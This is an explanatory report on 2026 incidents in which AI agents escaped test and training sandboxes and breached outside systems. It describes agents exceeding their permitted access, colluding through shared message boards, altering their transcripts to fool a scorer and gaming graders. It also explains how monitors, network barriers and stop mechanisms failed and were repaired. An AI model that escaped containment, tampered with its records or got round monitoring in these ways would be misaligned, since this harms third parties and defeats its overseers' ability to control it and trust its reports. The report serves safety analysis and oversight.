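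## Test environments that agents got out of in 2026

When developers test how well a model can attack computer systems, they switch off the filters that normally block such work, so the test environment has to contain the model without them. In 2026, agents reached the internet during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents got past barriers its engineers had built, while Anthropic's tests had no barrier because of a setup mistake.

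### The environment OpenAI built

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve attacking software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves the attack worked.

Each agent worked in its own container, where it could run commands and programs. To limit outside access, OpenAI gave the containers no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software packages, though, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from a package service it hosted on its own network, which downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

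But the agents could reach the package service, which could reach the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in the service and got out through it. Many of the agents also shared one service and one password, so agents that were supposed to work separately could leave messages for each other there without exploiting any flaw.

### Two months of warnings

An agent in a training run left the first message on 12 May, asking others for a file it could not get. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the message board or its significance.

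| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Traced an alert to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym tasks | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
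| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research servers | Responded to an alert and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |

Staff traced the alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call team still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that staff expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking.

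The July repair closed the route agents had used to gain administrator rights and removed the shared password from new runs. But agents could still reach a service connected to the internet. Three attempts to get out failed on 6 July. Another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. On 9 July an agent that had broken out of its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead.

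The agents then found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face stopped them on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were probably its own.

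At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI was alerted to activity on its own network. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

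Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. A developer that ends an agent's run therefore also has to find and remove whatever it left behind.

### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

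They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

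Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell hundreds of others. Some agents also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Isolating agents from each other is therefore a separate safeguard from keeping them off the internet.

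At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity then fell sharply. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. It almost certainly wasn't a response to the attack, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack yet. The fall in activity suggests that a developer can disrupt even a large group of agents by ending their runs.

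#### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. If that share applies to all 898 tasks, about 270 to 360 cannot be solved as intended, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had already solved some of these tasks by other means.

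OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. The extra time made an escape more likely, because the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to find the board and join in.

Most of the agents on the board already had the correct flag for their task because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates flags. They kept going because ExploitGym's published description led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed.

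In July OpenAI described the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, better protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

OpenAI found that its training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the setup to reach the original, copied it and got a high score. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents probed their surroundings for weaknesses increasingly often. A gap in a training environment can therefore do lasting damage, because training may reward the model for finding it and make the model more likely to look for gaps elsewhere.

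### Limits of the outside review

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and had the right to remove non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, or check the claims in its own report. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had already shut down.

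Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time but thought that would probably change. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have. They found ordinary mistakes, such as a large amount of data missing from an early chart, and found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Their counts are therefore approximate, and their account may be too favorable to the agents.

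The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in at least 96 of them agents had altered the record of their own commands or the results. All the changes the investigators found were small experiments in preparation for fooling the scorer. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, or if the company did not count these experiments. This is worth settling because a monitor that reads altered records can miss what an agent did.

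### What critics wanted to know

Some criticism came before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported questions such as how the model had rationalised its behaviour. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked for "radical transparency". He wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack for others to study.

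The August reports answered many of these questions. Both quote the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI's gives a detailed timeline. Later criticism was about how much outsiders had been allowed to see. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" for the review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not agree to it.

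METR had asked for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The review covered neither how the behaviour arose in training nor whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI has given its own explanation of the training, but no outsider has confirmed it. OpenAI's report also says little about the people involved. It does not explain why the late-May warning failed to reach the right leaders, and says only that the company is still reviewing its response.

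### Repairs at each layer

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package service from the test environment. It also cut off the environment's outgoing connections, at least at first. It then began a broader redesign that assumes agents will sometimes break through one of the barriers.

| Layer | Weakness in July | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's computer | Agents broke out of containers | High-risk code must run in virtual machines |
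| The network | An indirect route led around the block | Two separate barriers, around the sandbox and around the wider group of servers |
| Supporting services | A shared service could reach the internet | OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing such services |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | It did not cover these tests | OpenAI requires it for tests and training in which its more capable models use tools |
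| Response | Staff let a suspect run continue | Staff must pause activity after a severe alert unless they can rule out danger |

Virtual machines would have made it harder for agents to break out of their containers, but they would not have closed the route through the package service. OpenAI's network changes address that route more directly by forbidding high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. OpenAI also says technical controls should prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits, which matters because agents gained full administrator rights over a group of servers on 19 July.

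As an exception, some high-risk work may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Like the package service, this is a permitted route to outside material. Despite the repairs, an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions again in September.

The company is also using its own models to attack the new environment and look for gaps. This should find problems faster than occasional staff checks, unless a model does not report a gap it finds.

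#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring software detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts reach on-call staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing software that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

If staff had received a severe alert at 12:03 on 19 July and followed this rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might have made even more difference on 27 June, because staff knew the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to stop the run. But this assumes they would have classed the alert as severe. The alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule mainly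 in connection with its newer monitoring of models' reasoning.

#### An alarm more than a day earlier

That monitoring uses software to read a model's written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI already used it in much of its training and for most internal programming work, but not in the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement extends to all other tool use.

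OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents that wanted to alter their transcripts showed little interest in altering the reasoning. Some apparently assumed the scorer would not read it. Agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might be less open.

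But OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the improved version would be expected to catch it. The company does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms, and no outsider has repeated the test.

An alarm raised a day before the break-in might also have come after the agents had left the sandbox. They regained internet access on 8 July and first extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, just over three days later.

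### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Anthropic's post, quoted by Willison (2026), the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

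The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models. As in OpenAI's tests, the agents had to capture a flag. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected. Claude came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

BTW Media reports that the internal model scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one application. The attacks exploited basic weaknesses in the organisations' systems, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find flaws that nobody knew about. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about whether Claude could have got out of a properly closed sandbox, but they do show that nobody had checked whether this one was closed. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address before each test would probably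 have revealed the mistake.

The false instruction that there was no internet connection made matters worse, because it gave the model good reason to think that any system it found was part of the test. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic thought Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had mentioned the connection. The company also said that models stopped when they could tell that the systems were real. That is encouraging, but a safeguard that depends on the model recognising its mistake works only after the model has attacked someone.

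Anthropic admitted that it and its partner could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly. In its first search, the company used AI agents to look through the transcripts, but they missed a set that it discovered in August. That set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases.

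On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model a live connection. A stronger network barrier could have prevented these actions only by stopping the test from running as intended, so the institute would have needed closer monitoring or a narrower list of permitted destinations.

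A partial restriction can also fail. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by outside researchers, describes about 18,000 posts on an old public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers think the agents were allowed to read websites but not write to them, and found a way to write anyway. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe these were different agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They had only the public posts to go on, so their account of the agents' task is a guess.

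Such behaviour extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder also describes a METR report from May 2026, for which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover up what they had done.

### Whether the agents tried to copy model weights

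OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt by the agents to copy model weights, but it does not say whether investigators looked for one. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' joint work before the attack on Hugging Face went into ways of deceiving the scorer, which a copy of the weights would not have helped with. According to BTW Media's summary of Anthropic's findings, the company found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

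This tells us little about how well the weights were protected against an agent that tried to take them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, and their review stopped at 13 July, before the agents took over the research servers. OpenAI does not say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to the storage where it keeps model weights. In its response to the incident, it promised further controls on access to the weights.

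If one of those secrets had given access to a 1 TB model, the agents would have had nearly three hours to copy it before the first attempts to stop the runs. They would have had to send almost 100 megabytes a second, or about 6 if they had first compressed the file sixteenfold. OpenAI's new controls include alarms for unusually large transfers, but OpenAI has not published the transfer rate that triggers them.

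## Training without live internet access at OpenAI

OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 repairing its research network, but on 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet again. The company paused training and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it now trains these models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead.

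According to OpenAI's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had already taken its models off the live internet before the September incident. It had built an "offline world" for them, and the agent found a way out of it. The October announcement therefore describes a repaired version of that environment, though some news reports presented it as a new approach that OpenAI adopted because of the incident.

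### A failed search and a slow stop

The agent had to work out from a set of clues who had written a blog post. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the search tool that OpenAI provided gave no useful results, so the agent tried and failed to reach public search engines directly. It then found a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up websites' network addresses, and used the limited outside connection this gave it to question a public chatbot. The agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

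This was much less serious than the July intrusion, but it happened despite the summer's repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the repairs had caused significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring alone increased the computing power used for the inference it covered by an estimated 20 per cent.

The monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and someone stopped it by hand only about two and a half hours later. If this alert counted as severe, OpenAI's 30-minute rule required staff to pause the run about two hours sooner.

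OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers, limited DNS lookups to approved destinations and decided not to resume training that model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked whether the company would find the root cause or just "slap a Band-Aid on this" and restart. Engineers can quickly correct a misconfiguration they know about, but it is harder to change an agent's tendency to look for another route when the permitted one fails. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI published training guidelines that address this tendency. They recommend cleaning up training data and penalising models that try to exploit their test environments, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

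### Learning to browse from stored pages

In its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI distinguishes research from settings where customers use its products. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, so OpenAI relies more on limiting what the model can reach.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents in training keep their web browsers, programming environments and tools for operating a computer, but their searches return pages that OpenAI indexed and saved earlier. OpenAI also uses simulated online environments. Agents can still practise choosing search terms, following links and comparing what they find, without their mistakes affecting real websites. They are allowed to communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

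In July, the package service fetched material from the internet at agents' request. A store of pages that OpenAI fills in advance does not need live internet access. But if agents share the store, they might use it as a message board, as they did the package service. The September guidelines recommend simulated attacks on every service that a model can access during training, including the stored web pages.

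OpenAI accepts that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). Unlike saved pages, real websites change, go offline and block automated visitors. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how well models trained without live access will perform compared with those trained on the live web.

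Any store of web pages also has gaps. If the page an agent needs is missing, the agent may be unable to complete its task by permitted means. In September, an agent in a similar position looked for other means. OpenAI could reduce this risk by checking in advance that the store contains what each task requires.

OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", so some tests may still use the real internet. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would be.

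### Offline models in a connected data centre

OpenAI's models have no permitted route to the live internet during training, but the servers around them keep some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists their purposes as metrics, logging and authentication, which means measuring how the work is going, keeping records and checking logins. The data centre is therefore not air-gapped, since an air-gapped one would have no outside connections.

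| | OpenAI's tests in July | OpenAI's training since October | Offline data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web material for agents | A shared service fetched software on request | Stored pages and simulations | Stored pages and simulations that staff carry in |
| Outside connections | Yes, including the package service | Some, for running and monitoring experiments | None |
| Where researchers work | Mostly elsewhere | Mostly elsewhere | At the data centre |

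OpenAI's wording can obscure the difference. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, refers to barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet" (a cluster is a group of servers that work together). But in October, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company had said that complete isolation was not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing needed outside connections. Both statements can be true if the barriers block general internet traffic but let a few approved services through. An agent looking for a way out would then have most reason to attack those services.

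### What OpenAI's automated attackers found

OpenAI tested its defences using teams of agents powered by its most skilled hacking models. It gave them isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with code and details of how engineers had configured it. The agents tried to reach an outside server, cross internal security boundaries and exchange messages between tasks meant to be separate. TechCentral.ie reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens.

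The agents found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected, and these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages between isolated tasks through shared hardware.

OpenAI nevertheless says, in the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, that the agents did not discover any easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. This narrow claim leaves open the possibility that they found routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that would set off an alarm. The events of September showed that an alarm is not enough by itself.

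In response, OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to suppliers. It contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. It also added checks for hidden communication between agents.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Users who installed only official releases therefore still had the flaw months later. Even an AI developer that keeps its software up to date can be exposed this way, which is a reason to have several barriers and keep testing them.

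OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It has reserved computing power to attack its own environment continuously, and it now includes the results in its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether training and testing can go ahead.

These tests are more demanding than an ordinary security review because the attackers knew the system's design and could work at very large scale. But OpenAI ran the tests and reported the results itself. Its claim about undetected routes also depends on its monitors, which had weaknesses. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not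 verified the patches when they published their findings in October.

The results also apply only to models about as capable as the attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that more powerful models may find weaknesses these agents missed.

### A broken proxy and a faster stop

Another case became public on 6 November. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes an internal research model whose permitted connection, a proxy server, had stopped working. The model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon cloud services as it tried to reach the internet.

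In this case, as in September, the agent started looking for another route after its permitted tool had failed. Developers could design the system to suspend the run if, for example, a proxy breaks, and resume it only once an engineer has repaired the fault. This would not help against a model that was trying to get out from the start, but it would remove one common reason for an otherwise cooperative agent to test its limits.

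In its November statement, OpenAI drew a broader lesson from the July intrusion: "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". This is advice about designing safeguards, and it leaves open whether a better sandbox would have held. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the statement more strongly, as showing that isolated computing environments alone "could not contain highly capable models". The evidence supports OpenAI's more cautious wording, because the July sandbox had a weakness that a stricter design could have avoided.

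The same statement describes a fix for the slow stop in September. If a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A separate system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to halt a job. OpenAI built it into the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team writing a working stop mechanism. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models stop producing output.

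The 35 seconds start when the instruction arrives, not when the agent gets out. If the monitors again took almost 15 minutes to detect the escape, the agent would have internet access for about a quarter of an hour. That is much shorter than more than two and a half hours, but the agent could still send many messages, and programs it had started on other computers would keep running after its own output stopped.

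The offline period also ends before a model reaches the public. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and to the company's code, internal messages and other infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. A model that caused no trouble in training because it lacked the opportunity could have much more opportunity to cause it once employees are using the model.

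### Whether to isolate the whole cluster

The practical objection to stricter isolation is that research involves many people and tools. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained online about people constantly asking why the company did not simply disconnect its models. The engineer explained that training runs need many different resources, and that thousands of researchers are always creating, changing and testing the environments in which models learn. Each change can introduce a new gap. The engineer still considered secure sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

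Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that if a company separated its data centres from the internet, its research teams would in effect have to work inside them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He was not sure that the security benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

OpenAI's offline training partly resolves the engineer's objection, because the company found a way to disconnect its models while researchers continued to work remotely. It does not resolve Adler's objection, which concerns an offline data centre. But the automated attacks strengthened the case for such a data centre. When agents find flaws in almost every remaining connection, removing a connection gives more protection than patching it, because patches fix only the flaws that someone has found.

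Some of the harm from an escape also falls on people outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in November California's attorney general announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which agents had left their test environments. A company that considers only its own research delays will probably isolate its models less than the affected organisations would want.

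A company could start by isolating the clusters that train its most capable and least tested models. It could run its login service and store its activity records inside the isolated network, which would remove some of the connections that OpenAI kept. To get results out, researchers would still have to travel to the site or use a narrow, closely guarded channel. Isolation would not stop a model from sabotaging research inside the cluster.

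Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie, and it began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. These restrictions limit what the models can reach, but do not amount to an offline data centre.

Adler's doubt was partly about a company accepting the drawbacks alone. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. It wants common safety standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. If those standards required isolated clusters, every developer would face the same delays, though each would still have to move its researchers or find a safe way for them to work remotely.

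## Models withdrawn from customers: GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and Gemma

Keeping a model offline during training mainly inconveniences its developer's own researchers. Once the model is on sale, stopping it also means taking it away from customers, some of whom will object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all withdrawn models that the public was using, though none did so because it had lost control of the model. These cases are evidence of how quickly a company can end access and what obstacles it faces, but not of what would happen if a model resisted.

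| Model | Who wanted it withdrawn | Who held the weights | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft, which also sold it | Sales to developers |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | Anthropic and its cloud partners | An older preview, for some organisations |
| Gemma | A US senator | Anyone who had downloaded it | Downloads and access for developers |
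| LLaMA, after the leak | Meta | Anyone who had downloaded it | Everything |

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with an updated version that agreed with people far too readily. In a post on 2 May, the company wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

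By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

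OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to remove it. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later thought had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

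The rollback met little resistance, since few people wanted to keep a version that was only days old. OpenAI could do it only because it still had the earlier checkpoint. The same method would remove a more dangerous fault only if the fault arose in the latest round of training, since otherwise the restored version would have it too.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many subscribers protested online. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its manner and described it as a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week all of them had it in their menu. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

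Developers could buy access to GPT-4o throughout, so OpenAI had never stopped running it. The company had only removed it from ChatGPT's model menu and could restore it just as easily.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. Some business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised assistants until April, and OpenAI announced no change for developers at that point, which means it had kept the weights and was still running the model.

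OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o 190 days after its first attempt, which it had reversed in August when subscribers objected. The company was replacing a product and would presumably have moved faster in an emergency. But it was also under pressure to withdraw the model, because several families had sued over suicides in which they believed ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had played a part.

Training can encourage the kind of attachment users felt to GPT-4o, even though the model did not plan it. A developer that rewards a model for answers people like may also make that model harder to withdraw. A model that aimed to stay in use would have an obvious reason to be agreeable.

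### Five hours to suspend Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026. Anthropic had released it together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong filters for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was released only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models.

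| Friday 12 June, Eastern Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic received a written order from the Commerce Department |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access |
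| About 10 pm | Users had lost access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Fable 5. It had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The withdrawal extended to its partners. Amazon's notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), applied to all users in all regions. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its programming assistant Copilot, suspended Fable 5 on the same day. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

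### An export order against a hosted model

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

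It is doubtful whether these powers cover a hosted model. A customer who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but never the model's weights or code. In three opinions published from 2009 to 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

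The government's best reply is that customers could extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Access would then begin to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules don't usually treat technology as released just because someone could extract it with a lot of work. It considers the government's case stronger for employees who work directly with the weights.

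A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Who lost access, and who did not

The order applied only to foreign nationals, which under export rules means people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A developer that knew more about its users could have kept serving some of them. That would have been better for customers, but it would have been slower than cutting off everyone and would have left the model in use.

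Some organisations kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws. Anthropic had earlier given it to about 200 organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, names the American companies Cisco and Dragos among those that still had access a week after the order. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. This pattern makes sense for an export control but would make little sense as a way to stop a model that had become dangerous in itself, because an older version may have the same fault.

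The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* reported that the company had not commented on these employees' internal access. Anthropic said only that it had disabled the models for customers. The published terms would not have prevented its American employees from using them while customers had no access, including for the company's own research.

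Whether internal use continues matters more for loss of control than anything that happened to customers, because an order that ends only sales leaves a misbehaving model running inside the developer, where it could do the most damage.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

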